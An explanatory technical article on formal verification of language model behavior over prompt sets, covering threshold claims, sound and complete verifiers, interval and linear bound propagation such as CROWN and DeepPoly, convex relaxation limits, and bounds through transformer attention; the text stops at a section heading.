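# Can language model behavior be formally bounded over every prompt in a set?

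## What would it mean to prove a bound over a set of prompts?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have used it on chips and control software for decades. Researchers now apply it to neural networks as well, and have held a yearly competition for the tools since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, one obvious requirement is that no prompt in a stated set should push the model's harmful output, or an internal signal of harm, above a chosen level. A proof would cover every prompt in the set, including those that nobody tested.

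The first difficulty is stating the requirement. Programs often have natural correctness conditions, such as termination. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) contrast this with an image classifier, which is correct when it calls a dog a dog. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show dogs, and with such a definition the network would probably be unnecessary. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties that they can state. "Harmful" has no mathematical definition either, so every bound on harm has to replace it with something a computer can evaluate.

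### From a prompt to a probability

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabulary sizes differ between models, so the arithmetic below uses 100,000 as a round number. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers from a table with one row per vocabulary entry.

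Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the prompt. Each vector starts as an embedding, and a stack of layers then updates it. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer first runs an attention step, which adds to each position's vector a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. The model computes the weights from the vectors. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector separately and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

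After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by another table to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. This whole computation, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities for a single next token. To produce a response, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a response y₁y₂y₃… to a prompt p is therefore the product P(y₁ | p) · P(y₂ | p y₁) · P(y₃ | p y₁ y₂) and so on.

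Researchers can partly read the vectors in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in these vectors whose activation predicts, and causally affects, the expression of some concept. The simplest such structure is a direction, given by a fixed vector w that researchers associate with a concept such as violence. If r is the model's vector at one layer and position, a large dot product ⟨w, r⟩ suggests that the concept is active. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a linear probe of this kind to read the vector at the prompt's last token, possibly many layers before the output. Attention at that position has already had access to every earlier token.

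### The threshold claim

Let S be a prompt set, meaning a stated collection of token sequences. Let g be a quantity that the model determines for each prompt, and t a number. The threshold claim is then:

*for every prompt p in S, g(p) is at most t.*

A specification is S, g and t written precisely enough for someone to prove or refute the claim. Each problem in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe consists of a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs, a network and a time limit. Because S is finite, the claim means that the largest value of g over S is at most t, so proving it is an optimization problem. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses this form for text classifiers, where g is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, and t is zero.

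The word "every" makes the claim strict. One exception refutes it, and it makes no difference how rare or strange the exception is.

The claim's usefulness depends mostly on S. The table compares five prompt sets, assuming a vocabulary size of 100,000 where the number of prompts depends on it.

| Prompt set | What may vary | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Template with free slots | The tokens in m marked places | 10¹⁰ for two slots |
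| Synonym substitutions | Each word, within its own list of replacements | 10³¹ for a median film review |
| Free suffix | The last k tokens | 10¹⁰⁰ for k = 20 |
| Edit-distance ball | Up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions | About 10⁷ for one token edit to a 50-token prompt, 5 × 10¹³ for two |
| All prompts up to length n | Everything | About 10⁵⁰⁰ for n = 100 |

A template suits a product that inserts a user's words into a fixed form. A free suffix is mathematically a template with all its slots at the end, but it represents an attacker who appends to a harmful request whatever string makes the model comply.

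The synonym figure comes from Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They took each word's eight nearest neighbors in a space of word vectors, removed replacements that made the text unnatural, and let every word in a review change at once. Because the choices for each word multiply, the largest set for any one review had 10²⁷¹ members. They also chose the lists so that the correct label should stay the same across the whole set, which makes sense for a classifier of film reviews. A bound on harm does not need that restriction, and an attacker will not follow it.

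An edit-distance ball contains only the texts within a set number of edits of one text, but the share of texts with a proven guarantee still falls quickly as that number grows. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained news classifiers specifically so that such proofs would succeed. They proved that the classifier's answer stayed correct under any single edit for 38.80% of test articles, and under any two edits for 13.93%.

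When people ask whether *any* prompt could make a model misbehave, they usually have in mind all prompts up to some length n. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a claim about every prompt in a set is tractable only when the set has structure that a symbolic description can capture, and a length limit alone doesn't provide that structure.

### What to bound

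The easiest g is a next-token score, meaning the logit or probability of one token, or the difference between two logits. Evaluating it takes one forward pass. A bound on it can state, for instance, that the probability that the reply's first token is "Sure" never exceeds 0.01. An internal feature takes even less computation, since the forward pass can stop at the layer where the feature sits. But the feature's units have no meaning outside the model, so t has to be chosen from data, and a low reading does not by itself show that the model's behavior is harmless.

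People want to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response. Defining that probability requires a rule, called an oracle, that labels each response as harmful or not. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the oracle to be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any guarantee holds only relative to the chosen oracle, so if a classifier misses a cleverly phrased recipe for a poison, that response counts as harmless in the proof.

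The specification also has to state how the software samples tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so plain sampling can produce any possible response, and t = 0 is impossible if the oracle labels even one response harmful. Even a small positive t can permit many harmful responses. If t is one in a million, a service that answers a billion prompts from S each day could produce a thousand harmful responses daily and stay within the bound.

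A claim about whole responses is much harder to prove than one about a single forward pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of length 100, and g is a sum over all the harmful ones. Each term is a product of probabilities from up to 100 forward passes, and each pass takes the tokens already sampled as part of its input. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing neural network verifiers target deterministic relations between input and output and cannot handle this combination of random sampling, repeated passes and decoding rules.

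A bound on a whole response can sometimes be derived from bounds on single forward passes. Suppose that harm means that one forbidden token appears somewhere in the first L tokens of the response, although few harms can be reduced to one token. If its next-token probability is at most q after every prompt in S, with or without a partial response following the prompt, then the probability that it appears in those L tokens is at most L times q. With q at one in a million and L at 500, the bound is 0.0005, which may be good enough. However, the single-pass claim now has to hold for every prompt in S followed by any string of up to 499 tokens, so even a modest prompt set grows into something like the set in the last row of the table.

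### Sound, complete, certificate

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a specification. It is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the claim or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the claim. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which the network is f(x) = x and the claim is that the output is at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The claim is false because 0.99 is an allowed input and its output, 0.99, is less than 1.

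Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete compute an upper bound that may be higher than the true worst case. If the bound is below t, the claim holds, but if it is above t, the claim may be either true or false. The field treats a wrong answer as much worse than an inconclusive one, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

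A *certificate* is a checkable proof that a threshold claim holds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines it strictly, as a finite object that a deterministic checker can validate. For linear constraints, the object can be a list of multipliers. Given x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3, the multipliers 1 and 2 certify that x + 2y ≤ 8, because adding the first inequality to twice the second gives that result. Finding good multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition and doesn't require trusting the search. Many papers, including Jia and colleagues', use the word more loosely for any bound from a sound method.

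Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks compute with rounded ones, so a quantity proved to be just below t could come out above it on actual hardware. This is a practical problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly, but borderline outputs are still a problem.

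### Three guarantees that sound alike

Headlines and abstracts about "provable" or "certified" language model safety can refer to quite different statements.

The threshold claim is a guarantee over every prompt in a set. Nothing in it is random except, possibly, inside g.

A guarantee over all responses to one prompt fixes p and bounds the probability that the model's answer to p is harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues compute such bounds without sampling error by exploring possible responses in order of probability and counting those they haven't reached as undecided. This is a threshold claim in which S contains only p, and all the difficulty is in bounding g. The result doesn't cover any other prompt, even the same request with a comma moved. The method of Nazeri and colleagues gives a proven lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that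 it is safe. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the few most likely tokens at each step, so their results describe a restricted version of the model's output.

The remaining kind is a statistical certificate. Someone draws random prompts from a distribution, checks each one, and concludes with stated confidence that at most (or at least) some share of the distribution is bad. Wadhwa and colleagues do this in addition to their per-prompt bounds. They find with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution are risky for every model and task they tried, which is strong evidence of danger.

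Sampling is weak evidence of safety against an attacker. Suppose a template with two free slots gives 10¹⁰ prompts, and none of 10,000 drawn uniformly at random exceeds t. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact method for such data, then gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000), or about 0.05%, on the share of bad prompts at 99% confidence. The set could still contain about five million bad prompts. The 0.05% limit may be what matters for ordinary users whose prompts resemble the sample, but an attacker can search for bad prompts and needs only one.

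### Counting every case, and why attacks cannot replace it

Running the model on every prompt in S and comparing g with t is sound and complete, rounding aside, and requires no theory. For one free slot and a next-token score, this takes 100,000 runs. At a thousand runs a second, that is under two minutes, so this is the sensible way to get a guarantee over such a set. Two slots take 10¹⁰ runs, or about four months at the same speed. A cluster a thousand times faster could finish two slots in three hours, but three slots would take it about 30 years. Twenty slots take 10¹⁰⁰ runs, which is beyond any possible hardware.

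Huang and colleagues had this problem even with models far smaller than a chatbot. They allowed typos that replace a letter with a neighbor on the keyboard. One seven-word sentence has 2,951 variants with up to three typos. The longest sentences in the same test set have 206 variants with one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three, which was too many to check exhaustively in practice.

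Agarwal and colleagues state that, in the worst case, any sound verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the set, however cleverly it chooses them. Any prompt it skips might be the single exception, and the answers to the others can't rule that out. To use fewer queries, a verifier needs to know more about the system, most directly from the weights.

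The same gap limits what we can conclude from a failed attack. Finding a bad prompt p′ refutes the claim, since the worst case is at least g(p′), but an attack that finds nothing shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt it tried. Searching can't turn that lower bound into an upper bound unless it covers the whole set.

Because Huang and colleagues could still enumerate their smaller sets, they could measure the gap between resisting an attack and being right under every permitted typo. They trained a sentiment classifier to resist an attack called HotFlip, which searches for the most damaging substitutions, and then attacked it with up to three typos per sentence. It kept the right answer on 74.9% of test sentences, but an exhaustive check showed that it was right under all permitted typos on only 25.8%. So for about half of the test sentences, the attack failed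 even though there were typos that would have made the classifier wrong. One such typo was "sern" for "seen" in the sentence about the million times.

These were small convolutional classifiers facing a fairly simple attack from 2018, and a stronger search would have closed some of that gap. The gap also varied a lot with the prompt set. For synonym substitutions, where the largest set had 5,136 members, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%, so counting failed attacks gave nearly the right result. But the researchers needed the exhaustive check to find out whether the gap was large or small.

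## How do verifiers compute a worst-case bound through a network?

A verifier that reads the weights can bound a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once, rather than running prompts one at a time. It computes limits on the values in the first layer, uses them to compute limits on the second layer, and continues until it reaches the quantity in the claim. Researchers call this bound propagation. To be sound, the limits must contain every value the network can produce from those inputs, and they usually contain some that it can't.

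The methods are easiest to follow on a feed-forward network, which resembles the MLP part of a transformer. Each layer takes a vector h, computes z = Wh + b with fixed weights W and biases b (an affine step), and applies an activation function to each number in z. The examples here use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input can be any point in a continuous region. Prompts are discrete, and attention needs further rules, but the core calculation is the same.

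### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives each neuron (each number in a layer) a lower and an upper limit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write a layer's intervals as a vector of centers μ and a vector of radii r. An affine step then turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

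where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The center moves as any ordinary input would. The radii add up without cancelling, because in the worst case every incoming value sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the result furthest. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes.

A simple example is the network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x anywhere in [−1, 1]. When x is negative, the second term is zero and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the claim that f never exceeds 1.5 is true.

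IBP can't prove it. Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so does the first ReLU's output, and the second's lies in [0, 1]. IBP therefore bounds their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The difference can't reach 2, because that would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x ≤ 0 in the second, and both neurons have the same input x. IBP doesn't account for this because it bounds each neuron's output separately.

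### Writing the claim as a linear function

Before improving on intervals, it helps to put the claim into a standard form. Gowal and colleagues use

cᵀz + d ≤ 0,

where z is the output of some layer, c is a fixed vector and d a fixed number. Many threshold claims fit. For a margin between two logits, c has a 1 in one token's place and a −1 in the other's. For an internal feature, c is the feature's direction w and d is −t, and the verifier can ignore all later layers.

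A cap on a next-token probability is nonlinear in the logits, but it can follow from a bound on the difference between two logits, which is linear. If one token's logit is always at least m below another's, its probability is at most 1/(1 + eᵐ). Proving that the logit of "Sure" is always at least 4.6 below that of one other token therefore keeps the probability of "Sure" under 1%.

A verifier can also fold the claim into the network's last affine step, which makes the bound tighter. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 1] and the model computes two logits, A = 2h and B = 2h − 1. Bounding each logit separately gives A in [0, 2] and B in [−1, 1], so B − A could be as high as 1. But subtracting the formulas first gives B − A = −1 for every h. Gowal and colleagues do this only at the last layer. The next family of methods does something similar all the way back to the input.

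### Lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation bounds a neuron above and below with linear functions of earlier values. Its best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly works in nearly the same way. According to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), it stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, each as both a number and a linear expression.

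Affine steps are already linear, so only the activation function needs approximating. Suppose the verifier knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) is exactly z, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0. The neuron is unstable if l is negative and u positive, since the function then has a bend inside the interval. In that case two straight lines enclose it:

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any fixed a from 0 to 1.

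The upper line joins the function's two endpoints, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope a. Replacing the exact function with a larger, simpler set of possibilities in this way is called a relaxation.

CROWN and DeepPoly then work backward from the claim, a process called backward substitution. For an upper bound:

1. Start with the quantity in the claim, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
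2. Replace each output with a positive weight by its upper line, and each output with a negative weight by its lower line. Subtracting something smaller leaves a larger total, so the result is still an upper bound.
3. Substitute z = Wh + b, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the layer before. Terms that come from the same earlier neuron combine, and may cancel.
4. Repeat until only the input x is left.

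The result is a guarantee that the quantity is at most A·x + B for every x in the region. If the region is a box with center x₀ and half-width ε in every direction, this bound can't exceed A·x₀ + ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …) + B. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still uses this procedure and calls the final step concretization.

In the worked example, the first neuron's input x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so it is stable and its output is exactly x + 1. The second neuron is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1. Its upper line is (x + 1)/2 and its lower line is ax. It has weight −1 in f, so the upper bound on f uses its lower line:

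f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − ax = 1 + (1 − a)x.

This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2 − a. The lower bound on f uses the upper line, which gives f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2. This is never below 0.

| Method | Computed range of f | Proves f ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | No |
| Lines with a = 0 | [0, 2] | No |
| Lines with a = 1/2 | [0, 1.5] | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Lines with a = 1 | [0, 1] | Yes |

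The two failures are not evidence against the claim. With a = 0, the linear bound reaches 2 at x = 1, but the network's real output there is 1. The relaxation gap, the difference between the computed bound and the true worst case, is also 1. A verifier can always run the network at the point where the bound is highest. If the real output there exceeds the threshold, the verifier has found a counterexample, and otherwise it should report "unknown".

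### Choosing the slopes

Every a between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but the table shows how much the choice matters. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU at each neuron, but that area is only a rough guide to the bound on the claim. In the worked example, u and |l| are equal, so every slope leaves the same area, and the rule picks a = 1, which happens to work. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule with a strict inequality, which would pick a = 0 and fail.

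*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the slopes for the claim being checked, using a method now called alpha-CROWN. The method computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, returns any slope that leaves [0, 1] to that range, and repeats. In the example the bound is 2 − a, so the search moves a up to 1. A poor search for slopes can't make an unsafe model look safe, as a weak attack can, because the resulting bound is looser but still true.

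The best slope depends on the claim. For a lower bound on ReLU(x) alone, with x again in [−1, 1], a = 0 gives the correct answer, 0, but a = 1 gives −1, which is worse than the bound from plain intervals. Alpha-CROWN can use a different slope for each claim.

Changing the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u for later neurons, which brings the two lines closer together. A standard alternative is to give the relaxed problem to a linear programming solver, which finds the best possible bound for fixed values of l and u but can't improve those values as it runs. In one illustration in *Fast and Complete*, optimizing the slopes soon gave a tighter bound than such a solver. The paper reports that its method is one to two orders of magnitude faster.

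### Zonotopes

Some methods require both lines to have the same slope, u/(u − l). The enclosed shape is then a zonotope: a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Zonotopes make it easy to work forward from the input. In the example the common slope is 1/2, and the second neuron becomes

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4,

where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1 that stands for the approximation error. Subtracting this from x + 1 gives f = x/2 + 3/4 − e/4. With x and e both free to vary between −1 and 1, f lies in [0, 1.5]. Part of the dependence on x has cancelled, which intervals could not do.

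*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places zonotope methods such as DeepZ in the same family as CROWN, but with the upper and lower bounding lines for each activation required to have equal slopes. Letting the slopes differ usually gives tighter bounds. On two large image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues proved robustness to input changes 19% to 26% larger than an equal-slope method could, in roughly twice the computing time.

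### Where the looseness comes from

Interval bounds are loose mostly because they ignore correlations between values, which loosens them even in layers with no activation function. For example, with inputs x and y in [−1, 1], one layer might compute s = x + y and d = x − y, and the next (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, which are x and y again. IBP bounds s and d by [−2, 2], and then gives the final outputs the same bounds, although their true range is [−1, 1]. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Backward substitution gives exact bounds for this example.

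Linear methods lose precision at unstable neurons. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is u|l|/(u + |l|). If l = −1 and u = 1, this distance is 0.5, and if looser limits from earlier layers widen the interval to [−2, 2], it doubles to 1. Loose limits can also make a neuron look unstable when its true input never changes sign, so the verifier approximates a ReLU that it could have treated exactly. Errors therefore compound with depth, and Salman and colleagues warn that this can be a particular problem for very deep networks.

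Linear methods also lose some correlations between neurons. The lines that bound each neuron depend only on its own l and u, so the verifier allows for all neurons in a layer reaching their worst values together, even if no input makes that happen.

In a test on a text classifier, linear bounds certified far more cases than intervals did. Xu, Shi and colleagues built a tool, auto_LiRPA, that automatically applies linear bounds to any network whose operations it has rules for, including transformers. Where one vector feeds several later steps, as in the residual stream, the tool adds up the weights from each step. They tested it on a transformer, trained in the ordinary way, that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive. The model classified 82.0% of test sentences correctly. When an attacker could replace one word with a listed synonym, the certified rate (the share of test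 cases for which the verifier proves the claim) was 0.6% with intervals and 65.0% with linear bounds. With up to six replacements, the rate was still 0.6% with intervals and fell to 38.7% with linear bounds.

In that experiment, each word added its own term to A·x, so the program could find the exact maximum of the linear function over all allowed replacements by working one word at a time, with no need for a box in the concretization step. Linear bounds worked poorly on an LSTM, an older type of language network, where no method proved more than 0.6% after ordinary training.

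Each kind of operation needs its own pair of lines. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords. A mistake in a rule for choosing these lines could make a tool certify false claims, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses how to check the rules by machine.

### What the bounds cost

The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, and to get good values for these, the verifier first has to run a separate backward substitution for that neuron. Zhang and colleagues give the total computation as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons each. A forward pass takes about mn² multiplications, so a full CROWN analysis takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass per neuron. This was manageable for their image classifiers, where analyzing a network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

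If a model has a few million neurons, testing all 100,000 prompts of a template with one free slot takes less computation than a full CROWN analysis and gives an exact answer. With two free slots and 10¹⁰ prompts, the analysis takes thousands of times less computation than testing every prompt, but its bound may be too loose to use.

A verifier can reduce computation by using intervals to compute l and u and running backward substitution only for the claim itself. For a claim about a single number, this takes a small multiple of the computation in a forward pass, but the looser limits make the final bound looser too. A verifier can also stop each substitution after a few layers. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tried this on eight image classifiers with six or nine layers and found that each further layer brought less benefit. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural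 Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies backward substitution as DeepPoly's main bottleneck and speeds it up with graphics processors. Alpha-CROWN needs more computation because it recomputes the bounds each time it adjusts the slopes.

### How tight can a relaxation get?

Choosing better slopes can tighten the bound only up to a limit. For a single ReLU taken alone, the tightest convex region containing its graph is a triangle, where convex means that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The triangle's sides are the upper line and the two pieces of the ReLU. Any pair of lines that CROWN or alpha-CROWN uses encloses this triangle, so neither method can give a tighter bound than the triangles allow.

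Salman and colleagues computed that best bound by solving linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years in total. One of their networks classified handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained to resist attacks. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. A fast method with simple slopes proved that the network would stay correct on 28.7% of test images. The best possible relaxation raised this to 38.4%. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit proved 65.6% and showed that the true figure was no higher than 83.8%. Better lines therefore closed only a small part of the gap, even in a network this small. The gap was much narrower for networks trained with such bounds in mind.

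The triangle bound can be loose even for a function as simple as the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both numbers lie in [0, 1], the maximum is at most 1, but the triangle gives a bound of 1.5. Changing a doesn't help, because the loss comes from the upper line. Rewriting the network doesn't help either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites an earlier proof that triangles can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this maximum.

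It helps to consider x₁ and x₂ separately instead of only their difference. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives an upper bound of exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) derives the tightest relaxation of this kind for a neuron whose inputs lie in a box. The barrier that Salman and colleagues measured therefore applies to methods that reduce a neuron's inputs to a single number before relaxing it. A relaxation of one neuron can avoid it by treating the inputs separately.

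Other methods relax several neurons together, or use semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that takes more computation. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that one semidefinite method took two to three hours on a graphics processor to check a single property of an image classifier. CROWN and DeepPoly are far faster, but running them longer does not improve their bounds.

Even unlimited computing time would not make a fixed convex relaxation exact for every network. Mao and colleagues' proof starts from a small example. The first part of a network maps one input to the point (2, 0) and another to (0, 2), but maps no input to the midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 at every point the first part can reach. A verifier that relaxes one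 layer at a time therefore can't prove any lower bound above 0, however many neurons it handles together. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

Mao and colleagues show that if a verifier relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, the error can still be arbitrarily large for some networks. These worst cases don't imply that the bound for a particular language model will be poor, but they do mean that a complete verifier needs something besides a convex relaxation. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the current version of alpha-beta-CROWN starts with a linear bound. If that is inconclusive, it splits the input region into smaller pieces and bounds each one.

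## Why is attention hard to bound?

The rules for affine steps and ReLUs cover the MLP in each transformer layer, but they don't cover attention. A ReLU depends on one number, so two lines can enclose it. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the prompt, and then divides by a sum over many positions. Each attention layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel. At position i, one head works as follows:

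1. From each position's vector, the model computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v.
2. It gives each position j a score, which is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ divided by the square root of their number of coordinates.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which are positive and sum to 1.
4. The head's output is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight.
5. The model maps this output back to full size and adds it to the residual stream.

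The first and last steps are affine, so a verifier can substitute through them exactly. It has to relax the products in steps 2 and 4 and the softmax in step 3. Most transformers also apply layer normalization, which rescales each vector before or after attention, and the verifier has to relax that too.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

Suppose the verifier knows that x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Neither x − a nor y − c can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on xy that is linear in x and y:

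xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

In the same way, (x − a)(d − y) is never negative, which gives an upper bound:

xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

The bounds are two planes, one below the curved surface xy and one above it. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used these planes in the first verification method for transformers. It proved that no other valid plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface.

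The lower plane's error is (x − a)(y − c), so it can be as large as the product of the two widths. Suppose a head's queries and keys have 64 coordinates, each with a range of width 1. The error in a score can then reach 64/√64 = 8. Softmax exponentiates scores, so this error can change the exponential by a factor of exp(8), or about 3,000. If each range has width 0.1, the error is at most 0.08, which changes the exponential by at most about 8%. Attention is therefore fairly easy to bound when the bounds on its inputs are tight, but very hard once earlier layers have loosened them.

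The planes also don't reflect any connection between x and y. When a position attends to itself, its query and key come from the same vector. In the simplest case, x = y with both in [−1, 1], so their product, x², lies in [0, 1]. The lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which drops to −3 at x = 1. Plain intervals give a tighter lower bound of −1.

### Bounding the softmax

Shi and colleagues bound the softmax one operation at a time. The exponential curves upward, so the straight line between its endpoints is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. They add the bounds on the exponentials, bound the reciprocal of the sum in the same way, and multiply it by the numerator using the planes above. Because the sum is in a denominator, its lower bound has to stay above zero. To ensure this, they keep each tangent point less than 1 above the score's lower limit, even where a higher point would fit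 the curve better.

Splitting the softmax loses the fact that each exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Take two scores, each in [−1, 1]. The first weight really lies between 0.12 and 0.88. With intervals, the numerator can be as high as 2.72 and the sum as low as 0.74, so the computed weight can reach 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. The remedy is to divide the numerator and denominator by the numerator, which gives

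weight₁ = 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

Interval arithmetic on this form gives the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used this form.

Backward substitution needs more than the two end values, because it replaces each weight with a function of the scores, and that function can be loose in the middle of the range. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derived curved bounds that fit more closely. One set keeps the split into exponential and reciprocal but uses the curves themselves as bounds wherever they bend the right way. The other starts from the logarithm of the softmax, which is the negative of a well-studied convex function called log-sum-exp. Their formulas give these limits for the example when the two scores are equal and the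 true weight is 0.5:

| Type of bound | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curved, exponential and reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curved, log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Wei and colleagues proved that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the other two. They proved the same for the lower bound, but only for two scores. With more scores there are exceptions, though their numerical tests suggest these are uncommon. Convex optimization software can use the curved bounds directly, but backward substitution needs linear versions.

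*GaLileo* (2024) keeps the bounds linear but relaxes the softmax as one function of all its scores, rather than piece by piece. It reports certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues, in similar running time. A certified radius is the largest distance an input can move before the verifier can no longer prove the claim.

### What it costs to forget that weights sum to one

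Suppose a verifier has found that three attention weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these intervals allow the first two weights to be equal, both at 0.5. But attention weights must sum to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

If the values at these positions are −1, 1 and 0, the head's output is the second weight minus the first, which is −0.2. A verifier that used a separate interval for each weight could only show that the output is between −0.4 and 0, so it couldn't prove that the output is negative.

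The loss can be worse when the values share a common component. If all three values are 10, the output is always 10 because the weights sum to 1. Separate intervals for the weights allow sums from 1 to 1.6, so the upper bound on the output rises to 16. The error grows with the size of the shared value, even though that value is known exactly.

According to Wei and colleagues, Bonaert's method enforces the constraint and Shi's doesn't.

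### Every position depends on the others

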